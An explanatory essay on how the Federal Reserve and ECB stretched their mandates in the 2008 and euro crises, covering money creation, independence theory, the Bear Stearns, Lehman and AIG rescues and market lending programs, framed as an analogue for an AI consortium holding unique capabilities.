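# Central banks in financial crises as an analogue for an AI consortium with unique tools

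## Central bank mandates, money creation and the case for independence

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's currency, steers short-term interest rates and keeps the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another. Law or treaty sets its mandate, meaning its goals and powers. In many countries the law also forbids elected politicians to instruct it, a protection economists call central bank independence. During the financial crisis of 2008 and the euro area's debt crisis of 2010 to 2012, the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) between them rescued individual firms, chose which markets received credit and set terms for elected governments. Much of the argument since then has been about mandate expansion, or mission creep, in which an institution takes on tasks that its founders did not clearly assign to it.

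These cases raise the question of what happens to a body with a narrow task when it alone has the means to stop a crisis. The usual answer is that it ends up doing far more than its task, because nobody else can act in time. For that answer to hold, the body must have a unique tool, meaning one that no other body can replace in the time available. There must also be no elected fallback, meaning no government or legislature with the legal power, money and speed to act instead. Where the fallback failed, it matters whether politicians lacked the power, lacked the will or were too slow. An AI consortium is a body that several states or firms set up to develop or hold the most capable AI systems under a limited charter. If its systems could do what nobody else's could, it might one day be in the same position as the central banks in 2008.

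### How a central bank creates money

*Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) explains that money today is a kind of IOU that everyone trusts. It consists of currency, deposits at commercial banks, and reserves, which are commercial banks' own deposits at the central bank. Commercial banks create most of it. The companion article, *Money Creation in the Modern Economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), explains that when a bank grants a loan, it credits the sum to the borrower's account, and this deposit is new money.

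A central bank creates reserves in the same way. When it lends $100 million to a commercial bank, it adds to its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, a $100 million loan that it owns and $100 million of new reserves that it owes. Nobody has to deposit the money first. Buying an asset works similarly. When the Bank of England buys a bond from a pension fund, according to the British campaign group Positive Money, it credits new reserves to the fund's commercial bank, which credits the same sum to the fund's account. Large-scale purchases change the balance sheet substantially. Between the 2008 crisis and the end of 2019, according to *The central bank balance sheet as a policy tool*, government bonds contributed most to the growth of what the Bank of England owned, and reserves contributed most to the growth of what it owed.

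Commercial banks create money too, but they cannot stop a panic themselves. When depositors demand cash or move to another bank, their bank must pay in currency or reserves, which it cannot create, and in a panic many depositors and lenders do this at once. A treasury must tax or borrow before it spends, and the legislature must approve the spending. During the pandemic in 2020, the US Treasury could pledge $50 billion from a standing fund to cover losses on the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, but a further $454 billion to $500 billion had to wait for a bill in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a report on emergency lending for members of Congress, describes the central bank's own ability to fund such loans as "virtually unlimited".

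A central bank's power to create money in a crisis has limits. The bank can create only its own currency, creating too much brings inflation, and the law restricts whom it may lend to and against what collateral. The power is also unique only under the laws in force when the crisis arrives. The treasury's slowness is partly a matter of choice, since a legislature could approve a much larger standing fund in advance.

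### Liquidity, solvency and Bagehot's rule

A firm is liquid if it has the cash to pay the debts due today, and solvent if it owns more than it owes. Take a bank with $5 million in cash and $95 million in long-term loans, which owes its depositors $90 million. It is solvent by $10 million, but if depositors ask for $20 million today, it cannot pay. It could try to sell its loans, but in a panic every bank is selling, and buyers may offer only 80 cents on the dollar. At that price all its loans would fetch $76 million, leaving the bank with $81 million against debts of $90 million. The shortage of cash would have made the bank insolvent, even though none of its borrowers had missed a payment.

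As lender of last resort, a central bank lends to solvent institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere in a panic. The classic rule, which *The Economist*'s editor Walter Bagehot gave in *Lombard Street* (1873), is to lend freely, at a high rate of interest, against security that would be good in ordinary times. Lending freely calms a run because depositors who know they can get their cash have less reason to withdraw it. The high rate deters banks that could borrow elsewhere and encourages the rest to repay once the panic is over. Requiring good security protects the central bank and excludes institutions that are beyond saving.

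Insolvent banks are hard to tell from banks that are only short of cash. In the example, the bank is solvent if its loans are worth their full value and insolvent if they are worth 80 cents on the dollar, and which value holds depends partly on whether the central bank lends. The central bank's judgement that a bank is only short of cash is therefore a forecast that its own decision helps to make true or false. *Independent or lonely?* (Mabbett and Schelkle, 2019) describes the accepted division of labour, in which the central bank supplies liquidity and the government deals with insolvent banks. The Congressional Research Service makes the same distinction for the Federal Reserve. The division is sensible, but a central bank may lend to an insolvent bank by mistake and not find out for months.

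Crossing it costs the public money in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose that in an ordinary year a central bank earns $12 million on its assets, spends $2 million on its own costs and pays the remaining $10 million to the treasury. It then creates $100 million to buy a company's bond. The company fails, and the bond returns only $94 million. Leaving aside interest on the bond, the central bank's profit falls to $4 million, and the treasury receives $6 million less than it expected. The government must tax more, borrow more or spend less. The public finances would be in the same position if the legislature had voted a $6 million subsidy to the investor who sold the bond. If the bond returned $80 million, the $20 million loss would equal two years of profit. Even then, the central bank could keep paying its bills with money it creates, so it might never have to ask the legislature for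 funds.

An operation that puts public money at risk or transfers it in this way, without a vote of the legislature, is a quasi-fiscal action. This is true even if the bond pays in full, because taxpayers carried the risk in the meantime. A treasury guarantee does not remove the cost either. The Congressional Research Service points out that, under the 2020 pledges, losses would still fall on the federal government.

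### The inflation argument for independence

In the popular version of the argument for independence, a government facing an election wants low interest rates because they raise spending and hiring before the vote, while most of the inflation comes after it. Workers and firms come to expect this inflation and build it into wages and prices, so the country gets the inflation without a lasting gain in jobs.

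The academic version is stronger because it doesn't assume a cynical politician. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) assumes a government that wants only what its citizens want and knows exactly what its policies will do. The problem still arises, and *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) stresses that it does so even in a society of identical households. It arises because people sign wage contracts based on the inflation they expect, and the government chooses actual inflation afterwards.

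The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, gives the model in a simple form. Let u be unemployment, n its natural rate (the rate that prevails when nobody is surprised), p inflation and e the inflation people expected. Then:

u = n − b(p − e)

Inflation above expectations lowers real wages, and firms hire; b measures how strongly unemployment responds. The policymaker would like unemployment at some target t below n, and inflation at zero. The loss to be made as small as possible is:

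½(u − t)² + ½gp²

where g is the weight on inflation. With expectations already fixed, the best choice is the point at which a little more inflation would cost as much as the extra jobs are worth, which gives gp = b(u − t).

Now put in some numbers: a natural rate of 6%, a target of 4%, b = 0.5 and g = 0.25. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 2%, which brings unemployment down to 5%. But if people expect 2%, the best choice is 3%, and unemployment falls only to 5.5%. If they expect 3%, it is 3.5%. The process stops at 4%, where inflation is just what people expected and unemployment is back at 6%. In the model people work all this out at once and go straight to 4%. The general result is:

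p = b(n − t)/g

A binding promise of zero inflation would have given the same 6% unemployment without the rising prices. But no one would believe a promise that wasn't binding, because everyone can see that the policymaker would gain by breaking it.

In 1983, Robert Barro and David Gordon developed this into a theory of actual inflation, in which inflation should be higher where the natural rate of unemployment is further above the rate politicians aim for. They also showed that a policymaker who cares about reputation may partly resist the temptation. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are hard to change, whereas Rogoff, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), proposed appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, doubling g to 0.5 halves inflation to 2% and leaves unemployment at 6%.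 But when a large shock such as a jump in oil prices hits the economy, this central banker does less to protect jobs, and employment swings more than it should. Rogoff therefore concluded that the extra weight on inflation should be large but finite.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and much of the discussion about how to design the ECB, to these ideas. It also cites studies from the early 1990s in which countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no higher average unemployment. These studies suggest that independence lowers inflation but do not prove it, since a public that hates inflation may well both grant independence and insist on stable prices.

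### Interest rates and rescues

Even if this argument is entirely right, it covers less than people often think. It concerns the interest rate, which affects the whole economy at once. In the model, everyone is better off when the policymaker cannot spring surprises, so handing the interest rate to an independent official harms nobody. Rescuing a bank, by contrast, shifts money from taxpayers to one firm's creditors, or risk from those creditors to taxpayers. People disagree about rescues because their interests differ, and legislatures exist to settle such disagreements.

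The results of a rescue are also harder to check. Mabbett and Schelkle note that defenders of independence often rest their case on clearly specified outcomes and close monitoring of them. Anyone can compare inflation with a target, but there is no way to prove that a crash would have happened without a rescue.

Rescues have a commitment problem of their own, which Kydland and Prescott illustrated with a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses exist, the government will put up dams and levees. Banks that expect a rescue have the same reason to take risks. This problem justifies giving rescue decisions to an independent body only if independence makes that body better at refusing rescues, and nothing in Rogoff's argument shows that it does. A central banker with a special dislike of inflation may not have the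 same dislike of bailouts, and one who watches a panic spread has as much reason to approve a rescue as any minister. The flood plain example instead suggests a law, passed beforehand, against building there.

There may be other good reasons to let an independent body make emergency loans, such as speed, expertise, or the danger that ministers would favour their friends. Those reasons need their own defence, and they point to a limited power. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would confine central banks as narrowly as possible to the stability of the monetary system. Some economists go further and doubt that independence can survive a serious crisis. Mabbett and Schelkle quote Allan Meltzer's remark that in a major crisis "independence vanishes", and Alan Blinder's view that cooperation with the government is then "both inevitable and desirable". Central banks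 also describe their own independence narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *What is the basic legal framework* says its operational independence applies to "the conduct of monetary policy", and the ECB's *Independence* page justifies the ECB's independence on grounds of price stability.

### The two mandates before 2008

Neither central bank had price stability as its only goal, although this is often claimed of both. The claim is badly wrong for the Federal Reserve.

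Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 to provide a safer, more flexible and more stable monetary and financial system, and lending to banks in need of cash was one of its main purposes. Congress added the economic goals in 1977, after debating more ambitious proposals, as the Richmond Fed (2011) recounts. The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* page lists them as "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". The law does not rank them. People call them a "dual mandate" because moderate interest rates tend to follow when the other two goals are met, as the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* page explains. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had no official figure for stable prices. Its definition of 2% inflation a year dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026).

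The ECB comes closer to the common description. Article 105 of the European Union's *Treaty establishing the European Community* (2006), the text in force in 2008, made price stability the ECB's primary objective. The bank also had to support the Community's general economic policies, whose aims included "a high level of employment", but only "without prejudice" to price stability, which took precedence if the two conflicted. On financial stability, the ECB was only to "contribute to the smooth conduct" of other authorities' policies. The treaty did not plainly assign it emergency lending to banks, which was close to the Federal Reserve's original purpose.

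The treaty was stricter still about governments. Article 101 prohibited monetary financing, the funding of governments with newly created central bank money. The ECB and the national central banks could not give a government an overdraft or any other credit, and they could not buy its debt "directly" from it. Whether they could buy the same debt from investors was later disputed in court. Under Article 103, no member state was liable for the debts of another. Article 100 did allow ministers to grant aid to a state in severe difficulties because of natural disasters or "exceptional occurrences beyond its control", which left elected governments some limited room to act as a fallback. The treaty's objectives are also harder to change than the Federal Reserve's, because amending them takes the agreement of every member state, whereas Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's goals by ordinary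 statute.

Article 108 forbade the ECB to take instructions from any government. The legal scholar Helmut Siekmann reads this guarantee as a means of safeguarding price stability, and the economists had argued for it on the same grounds. But its wording covers all the powers and tasks that the treaty gives the ECB, so decisions about lending to banks were as protected from elected governments as decisions about interest rates.

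## The Federal Reserve's rescue of individual firms in 2008

The ordinary powers of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) let it lend to banks that take deposits. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks, which mainly trade securities and arrange financing for companies, and American International Group (AIG) was an insurer. To help any of them, the Fed had to use Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed lending beyond banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Much of the argument about 2008 is over what that clause allowed the Fed to do.

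### Section 13(3) before 2010

Congress added the clause in 1932. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fed used it to make 123 business loans totaling $1.5 million by 1936, and then lent nothing under it to firms outside banking until 2008.

As the clause stood in 2008, before Congress narrowed it in 2010, at least five of the Fed's seven governors had to find that the circumstances were unusual and exigent. If five were not available, all who were available had to agree. The help had to be a loan, at an interest rate within the limits that applied to the Fed's loans to banks. The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from other banks. The loan had to be secured "to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it, which in these cases was the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

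Almost everything depended on that last condition, which set no numerical threshold. Yale New Bagehot's *United States*, a case study of the first Bear Stearns loan, reports that the Fed's lawyers took it to mean that the Fed had to be reasonably confident of full repayment when it made the loan, so a later loss would not make the loan unlawful. The clause did not cap the size of the loan, require the borrower to be solvent or require the Treasury's consent.

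### Bear Stearns, March 2008

On Thursday, March 13, Bear Stearns told the New York Fed that without a loan it would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning. The firm financed many of its nearly $400 billion in assets with repos, which are short-term loans, often overnight, backed by securities. Its lenders were refusing to renew them. Selling securities would not raise cash in time, because payment took three business days to arrive.

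The Fed did not supervise Bear Stearns and knew little about it. A New York Fed supervisor who wanted to send a team to inspect the firm's books asked where it was, and the chief of staff answered, "I don't know. Google it." Two senior New York Fed officials, William Dudley and Meg McConnell, opposed a loan. The staff relied on a rough measure of the hole a failure would leave in the payments system and on the amount of collateral Bear Stearns could offer.

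On Friday morning the Fed lent $12.9 billion against $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's securities. It passed the money through the commercial bank JPMorgan Chase, which would owe nothing if Bear Stearns defaulted. The interest rate was 3.5%, the Fed's ordinary rate for banks, although its own regulation called for a higher rate on loans under Section 13(3). The loan therefore lacked the high rate in Bagehot's rule, and it did not have the calming effect he expected from lending freely. Investors took it as a sign that Bear Stearns was finished, and the firm's shares fell nearly 40% in the first half-hour of trading. The two firms had announced that the credit would last up to 28 days, but that evening Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and New York Fed president Timothy Geithner told Bear Stearns's chief executive that he had to find a buyer before Monday.

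JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, but it would not take some of the firm's riskier assets without help. The New York Fed therefore set up a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy these assets, which had a book value of $29.97 billion. The Fed lent Maiden Lane $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent it the other $1.15 billion, which would absorb any losses first.

Interest aside, if the assets had fetched $29 billion, JPMorgan would have borne the entire shortfall of $0.97 billion. If they had fetched $27 billion, the shortfall would have been $2.97 billion, of which JPMorgan would have lost its whole $1.15 billion and the Fed the remaining $1.82 billion. JPMorgan's loan covered a fall of less than 4% in the assets' value, and the Fed bore any loss beyond that. The Fed also received any money left after both lenders had been repaid with interest.

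Bear Stearns repaid the Friday loan in full on Monday, with about $4 million in interest. Maiden Lane finished repaying its loan in 2012.

### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

Six months later Lehman Brothers, a similar firm, was in similar trouble. On the weekend of September 13 and 14, the British bank Barclays considered buying it. The Fed had financed a takeover of Bear Stearns but did not finance one of Lehman, which filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15. The crisis then became much worse.

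The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed had declined to help Lehman because the firm lacked adequate collateral. In his account, Bear Stearns had a buyer that would guarantee its debts, while Lehman had none after the Barclays deal collapsed. On this view, the law left the Fed no choice, because a loan to Lehman alone would have paid off the creditors who withdrew their money first and left the Fed with assets worth less than it had lent.

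The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). Ball reconstructed Lehman's balance sheet and its likely need for cash, and concluded that the firm had more than enough acceptable collateral for a loan that would have kept it alive for weeks, long enough to find a buyer or wind down in an orderly way. Ball also found no sign that officials measured the collateral that weekend before deciding it was too small. The Fed was already lending to the trading arms of Wall Street firms, Lehman's included, under a program it had opened in March. Ball argues that the real reasons were political: Paulson did not want to be responsible for another bailout, and officials underestimated the damage a failure would do.

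In *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives* (2013), William Cline and Joseph Gagnon argue that the Fed was right to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG but not Lehman, because Lehman was deeply insolvent and the other two were not.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cline and Gagnon ask whether Lehman was solvent, while Ball asks whether it had enough good assets to secure one particular loan. An insolvent firm can pass Ball's test, since a lender with collateral gets paid first and the unsecured creditors take the loss. Section 13(3) required security for the loan but did not require the borrower to be solvent. Ball therefore has the better legal argument, though he worked from years of later investigation and the officials had only a weekend to decide. Lehman's solvency matters more to whether a loan would have been wise, and it depends on what the firm's property and mortgage assets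 were worth in a market where nobody was buying.

The requirement for "adequate collateral" constrained the Fed less than Bernanke's account suggests, because the law let the New York Fed judge for itself whether the collateral was sufficient. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the Fed's other rescues that year also raised concerns about inadequate collateral.

### AIG, September 2008

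AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on someone else's debt. Many of the debts were backed by risky mortgages, and as the debts fell in value, AIG had to hand over cash as collateral. Its need for cash grew quickly, according to *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017), an appeal ruling on the rescue. On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it was short of $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend the figure rose to $45 billion and then to more than $75 billion. Lehman's bankruptcy on Monday made private loans even harder to find.

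On Tuesday, September 16, the Fed offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, which is still the largest under Section 13(3). The terms were far harsher than those for Bear Stearns. According to *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, a 2009 law review article by Posner and Vermeule, AIG had to pay 8.5 percentage points above an interbank rate of about 3% and pledge all its assets as collateral. The government would also receive 79.9% of the company's equity. The Treasury secretary had told AIG's chief executive that he would lose his job, and the chief executive told the board. The board accepted the loan, with one director dissenting, because the alternative was bankruptcy. The final agreement stated the price of the government's stake as $500,000 plus the Fed's commitment to lend.

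AIG drew $37 billion immediately and soon needed more than the $85 billion the Federal Reserve had first committed. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil* counts three further rounds of aid. The table shows the maximum commitments after each round, in billions of dollars.

| Date | Federal Reserve | Treasury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 85 (loan) | 0 | 85 |
| October 2008 | 122.8 (second credit line added) | 0 | 122.8 |
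| November 2008 | 112.5 (60 loan, 52.5 to buy assets) | 40 | 152.5 |
| March 2009 | 112.5 | about 70 | about 182 |

AIG never drew the full amount of its $85 billion loan, which it eventually repaid with around $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government gained at least $17.6 billion when it sold the shares it had received. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fed made more than $30 billion in profit on all its crisis lending under Section 13(3), with no losses, and over half of that profit came from AIG.

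These profits are good evidence against the common belief that the Fed lost the money it lent. They do not show that the loans were safe, since a lender can take a bad risk and still profit through luck.

### The legal dispute

Critics object that the Fed's rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG went beyond the lending that Section 13(3) allowed. The Fed wanted to remove $30 billion of assets from Bear Stearns but could not buy them under the clause, so it lent to a company that it had created and controlled, and that company bought them. A legal analysis by Alexander Mehra, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls such deals loans "in form" that in substance moved firms' assets onto the Fed's own balance sheet. The loss-sharing terms support Mehra's view, because the Fed would take nearly all the losses on the portfolio and keep whatever was left over if it did well, which made the Fed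 its owner in economic terms.

Posner and Vermeule make the same objection to the AIG deal. The law permitted loans, but a lender that receives most of a company's stock has in substance bought the company. They call the Fed's reading of the 1932 clause "strained" but think a court might have accepted it, because courts at the time generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of its own statute. In *Last Resort* (2018), Eric Posner extended the criticism to Bear Stearns. He argued that the law gave the authorities too little power for a crisis and that Congress should give them more, not that the Fed should have stood aside.

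The AIG deal can reasonably be defended as a loan, because AIG owed the money and paid it back, which a seller would not have to do. Private lenders to failing companies often demand shares as part of their compensation, and without the shares the public would have carried the risk while AIG's existing owners kept most of the gain. The Maiden Lane deal is harder to defend as a loan, because its borrower existed only to hold the assets.

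The courts considered whether the government could legally take its stake in AIG but never settled the question. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders. Starr argued that nothing in the Federal Reserve Act allowed the government to take equity in return for a loan, though it did not dispute that the Fed could lend to AIG.

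After a 37-day trial, Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, held that the government had taken its stake in AIG illegally, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worth zero without the loan. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* described this as the first time a court had decisively rebuked one of the government's responses to the crisis. On the day of the ruling, the Federal Reserve (2015) insisted that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective".

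The appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017 without deciding whether it was correct. Prost explained that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had already refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. The only ruling on whether the Fed could take the shares no longer stands, so the case does not establish whether the Fed acted legally.

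The case does show how little the courts could restrain a rescue. A rescued firm has usually just escaped bankruptcy and has little reason to sue, and after the 2017 ruling its shareholders may not be able to. Taxpayers bear the risk, but American courts rarely let people sue merely because they pay taxes. Starr did sue, but it argued that the government had been too hard on AIG's owners, and nobody in court argued that the government had been too generous to AIG's creditors.

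### Whether anyone else could have acted

In March 2008 Congress had not approved any money for the Treasury to rescue an investment bank. Bernanke knew that a loss on Bear Stearns would fall on taxpayers, and told Paulson that he would go ahead only if the Treasury would protect the Fed. Paulson replied, "I'm prepared to do anything." But the Treasury's lawyers concluded that it could not guarantee the Maiden Lane loan without a vote of Congress. Paulson instead sent a letter supporting the Fed's action and acknowledging that any loss could reduce the profits the Fed paid to the Treasury. He promised no money, but the letter amounted to a written admission that the rescue was a quasi-fiscal action.

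President George W. Bush approved the first loan to Bear Stearns before the Fed announced it. Officials briefed congressional leaders over the weekend, and Christopher Dodd, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, publicly backed the rescue. But Congress could not pass a law between Thursday night and Friday morning. The usual explanation, that the Treasury lacked the legal power and Congress was too slow, therefore fits Bear Stearns well.

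The explanation is weaker for September. Bear Stearns had exposed the gap in the Treasury's powers, and Congress had six months to fill it. In July Congress passed a law letting the Treasury support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies with government charters, and the Treasury used it to rescue them in September. Congress passed nothing similar for investment banks or insurers. The Treasury also had some legal room of its own. On September 19 it pledged up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created to steady the dollar's exchange rate, to guarantee money market funds. That sum could not have replaced the AIG loan, but it was many times any likely loss on Maiden Lane. The Treasury's lawyers might have been right to rule out a guarantee in March, but the department was willing to interpret an old statute broadly once the panic was bad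 enough.

None of this helped AIG once the run had started. Its need for cash rose from under $20 billion to more than $75 billion in a weekend, and the Fed lent to it on the Tuesday. Congress took two weeks to pass the rescue bill that followed, which was very fast for a legislature. Paulson submitted the bill on September 19, asking for authority to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets without court review. Critics called it a blank check that favored investment banks over homeowners. On September 29 the House of Representatives rejected an expanded version by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 778 points. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1, with unrelated tax breaks added to win over doubters. The House approved it on October 3, and Bush signed it the same day as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act.

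The vote of September 29 showed that a majority of the House was unwilling to act, though it is often cited as more evidence of slowness. The House had a bill in front of it, the power to pass it and the support of the president, both candidates to succeed him and its own leaders. Whether one regards the vote as irresponsible or as democracy at work, it was a different kind of failure from the one in March, and it is harder for the Fed's defenders to answer. An independent body that acts because the legislature has no time to decide may be doing what the legislature would want, but it cannot use that defense when the legislature has just voted no.

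Posner and Vermeule think such episodes follow a pattern. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to prepare, because the danger is uncertain and no group of voters is demanding a law. After it begins, a large assembly with committees and two chambers cannot keep up with events, and its members know they understand the problem less well than officials do. Posner and Vermeule draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt to argue that legislatures "come too late". Officials first stretch old statutes, since those are all they have. Then they ask for new powers, and the legislature trims the request and grants most of it. The October law fits this pattern. Congress added oversight bodies and released the money in stages, but it also let the Treasury buy almost any kind of security, which was more than Paulson had asked for. The Treasury soon dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets and bought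 shares in banks instead. It later used the money for carmakers, after the White House had failed to get a separate law for them.

This is persuasive as an account of October, but less so as a claim that legislators have "no real choice", since the House rejected the bill and passed it only after tax breaks were added. The July law also shows that Congress could prepare for a rescue when the firms were prominent enough and the administration asked. The account treats the Fed as part of the executive, as a legally independent agency working closely with the Treasury, which is a fair description of 2008. The Treasury secretary set Bear Stearns's deadline together with Geithner and announced the dismissal of AIG's chief executive, although Section 13(3) gave him no role. In these rescues the Fed acted with the elected administration and provided it with a power to spend that Congress had not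 granted.

The Fed only partly stepped back from rescuing individual firms after a new law gave the elected government $700 billion it could use instead, which suggests that the Treasury's lack of money was not the Fed's only reason for stepping in. In November the Treasury put $40 billion into AIG, and the Fed cut its main loan to the company from $85 billion to $60 billion. But the Fed also agreed to finance purchases of up to $52.5 billion of assets linked to AIG, so its total commitment fell only from $122.8 billion to $112.5 billion. The same month it took on new risk by joining the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, in guaranteeing more than $300 billion of assets at the bank Citigroup.

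## The Federal Reserve's lending to markets and foreign central banks

While rescuing individual firms, the Fed also began lending to whole markets. From 1959 to 2007, its ordinary loans to banks never exceeded $8 billion at any one time, according to the Congressional Research Service. But by 2008 American companies and households got much of their credit from investors who bought their debt, and in the panic those investors stopped buying. The Fed responded with programs open to every qualifying borrower in a market. These programs involved the Fed in credit allocation, or deciding which borrowers or markets receive credit, as distinct from setting the general level of interest rates.

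The first two programs, in March 2008, served the large securities dealers that trade with the Fed. After Lehman failed in September, the Fed added three more. The table gives the Congressional Research Service's figures for the five Section 13(3) programs, with dollar amounts in billions.

| Program | Who received the loans | Peak | Participants | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Securities dealers | 235.5 | 18 | 0.8 |
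| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Securities dealers | 146.6 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Money market fund facility (AMLF) | Banks buying commercial paper from money market funds | 152.1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies and banks issuing commercial paper | 348.2 | 120 | 6.1 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF) | Investors buying bundles of loans | 48.2 | 177 | 2.3 |

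### Commercial paper

Commercial paper is short-term debt that large companies and banks sell to cover wages, supplies and older paper coming due. Money market funds, which hold savers' cash and promise to return it on demand, were among the main buyers. When savers rushed to withdraw in September 2008, the funds cut back their purchases. On October 7 the Fed announced that it would buy three-month paper directly from the issuers. As with Maiden Lane, it lent to a company it had set up, which bought the paper.

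American issuers with a top credit rating, including the US arms of foreign banks, could take part. They paid a markup of one to three percentage points over a market benchmark for overnight interest rates, plus fees. With the benchmark at 1%, a company selling unsecured paper would have paid 3% a year, including a one-point markup and a one-point fee. At that rate, borrowing $100 million for 90 days would have cost about $750,000. Borrowers included companies outside finance, such as Harley-Davidson, McDonald's and Verizon, according to records the Fed released in 2010.

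Much of the paper was unsecured. The Fed's loan counted as secured because the borrower, the Fed's own company, pledged the paper it had bought. If an issuer had gone bankrupt, the fees would have covered some of the loss and the Fed would have borne the rest, without a Treasury guarantee. No issuer defaulted.

The October rescue law, which Congress passed four days before the announcement, let the Treasury buy commercial paper itself. But the Treasury had no program ready, and the Fed's purchases at their peak would have used up half of the law's $700 billion, which Congress was releasing in stages. The elected government could now act in the Fed's place, but not quickly enough or on a large enough scale.

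### The asset-backed securities facility

Lenders often bundle car loans, student loans and credit card balances into asset-backed securities and sell them to investors to raise cash for new loans. Sales of these securities collapsed in late 2008. On November 25 the Fed announced the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF), which lent to investors who bought newly issued, highly rated asset-backed securities. The loans lasted three years, or five for some securities based on commercial mortgages.

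The loans were also nonrecourse, so an investor could hand over the securities and owe nothing more. Suppose an investor bought $100 million of securities with $10 million of its own and $90 million from the Fed. If the securities fell to $85 million, the investor could hand them over and lose only its $10 million, and the public would lose the other $5 million. If they rose to $110 million, the investor would double its money, leaving aside interest.

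The Treasury agreed to absorb up to $20 billion of losses on as much as $200 billion of loans, using money from the October rescue law. There were no losses, and the Treasury received $0.7 billion of the program's income. The Treasury had imagined a $1 trillion program, but borrowing was voluntary and most investors chose not to borrow.

In the case of TALF, the elected government had the legal power, money and time to act. Working through the Fed let it support ten times as much lending as the sum it had put at risk, without going back to Congress, where the House had rejected the first rescue bill two months earlier. TALF is therefore better evidence of an administration avoiding the legislature than of a central bank acting because no one else could.

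### The first mortgage purchases

On the same day, the Fed announced that it would buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-backed securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the government agency Ginnie Mae. It would also buy up to $100 billion of debt issued by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders. The Fed bought the securities from investors at market prices and made no loans under this program. It did not need Section 13(3) because it used its ordinary power to trade government-backed debt.

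If homeowners defaulted, the guarantors had to pay, and the Treasury had promised to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac solvent. The Treasury therefore carried most of the default risk, while the Fed carried the risk that rising interest rates would reduce the value of what it had bought.

The usual explanation for the Fed's expanded role is weakest for these purchases, because the Treasury was already buying the same kind of security under the July 2008 law. It eventually bought about $225 billion. The Treasury would have had to borrow to match the Fed, and Congress limits its total debt. But it already had the power to buy these securities, a working program, and several months to ask Congress for a higher debt limit.

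### Monetary policy and credit policy

Marvin Goodfriend, a former research director at the Richmond Fed, made the best-known argument against this kind of lending in *Central Banking in the Credit Turmoil* (2011). He distinguished monetary policy, which changes how much money exists, from credit policy, which changes who gets it.

In monetary policy, the Fed might create $100 million of reserves and buy Treasury bonds with them, which increases the amount of money without favoring any private borrower. In credit policy, it might instead sell $100 million of its Treasury bonds and lend the proceeds to a carmaker. The amount of money is then unchanged, investors hold $100 million more government debt, and the carmaker has a loan. Goodfriend called credit policy a form of debt-financed fiscal policy because the Treasury could have produced the same result by borrowing $100 million and lending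 it to the carmaker. Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2008. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury issued extra debt to offset the inflationary effect of the Fed's lending.

Goodfriend concluded that the treasury and the legislature should decide on credit policy, because it puts taxpayers at risk and favors some borrowers over others. He made an exception for short-term loans to solvent, supervised banks against good collateral, where the risk is small. He also worried about the central bank's independence. If it makes fiscal choices, politicians will reasonably want a say in them, and may end up influencing interest rates too.

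The Fed replied that the two policies cannot be separated when credit markets freeze. Bernanke made this case in a January 2009 speech, *The Crisis and the Policy Response*. Companies and homebuyers pay the Fed's short-term interest rate plus a premium. If the Fed cuts its rate from 5% to 1% while the premium rises from 1 percentage point to 4, borrowers' costs fall only from 6% to 5%. Lending directly in the frozen market lowers the premium, so on this view it is a form of monetary policy.

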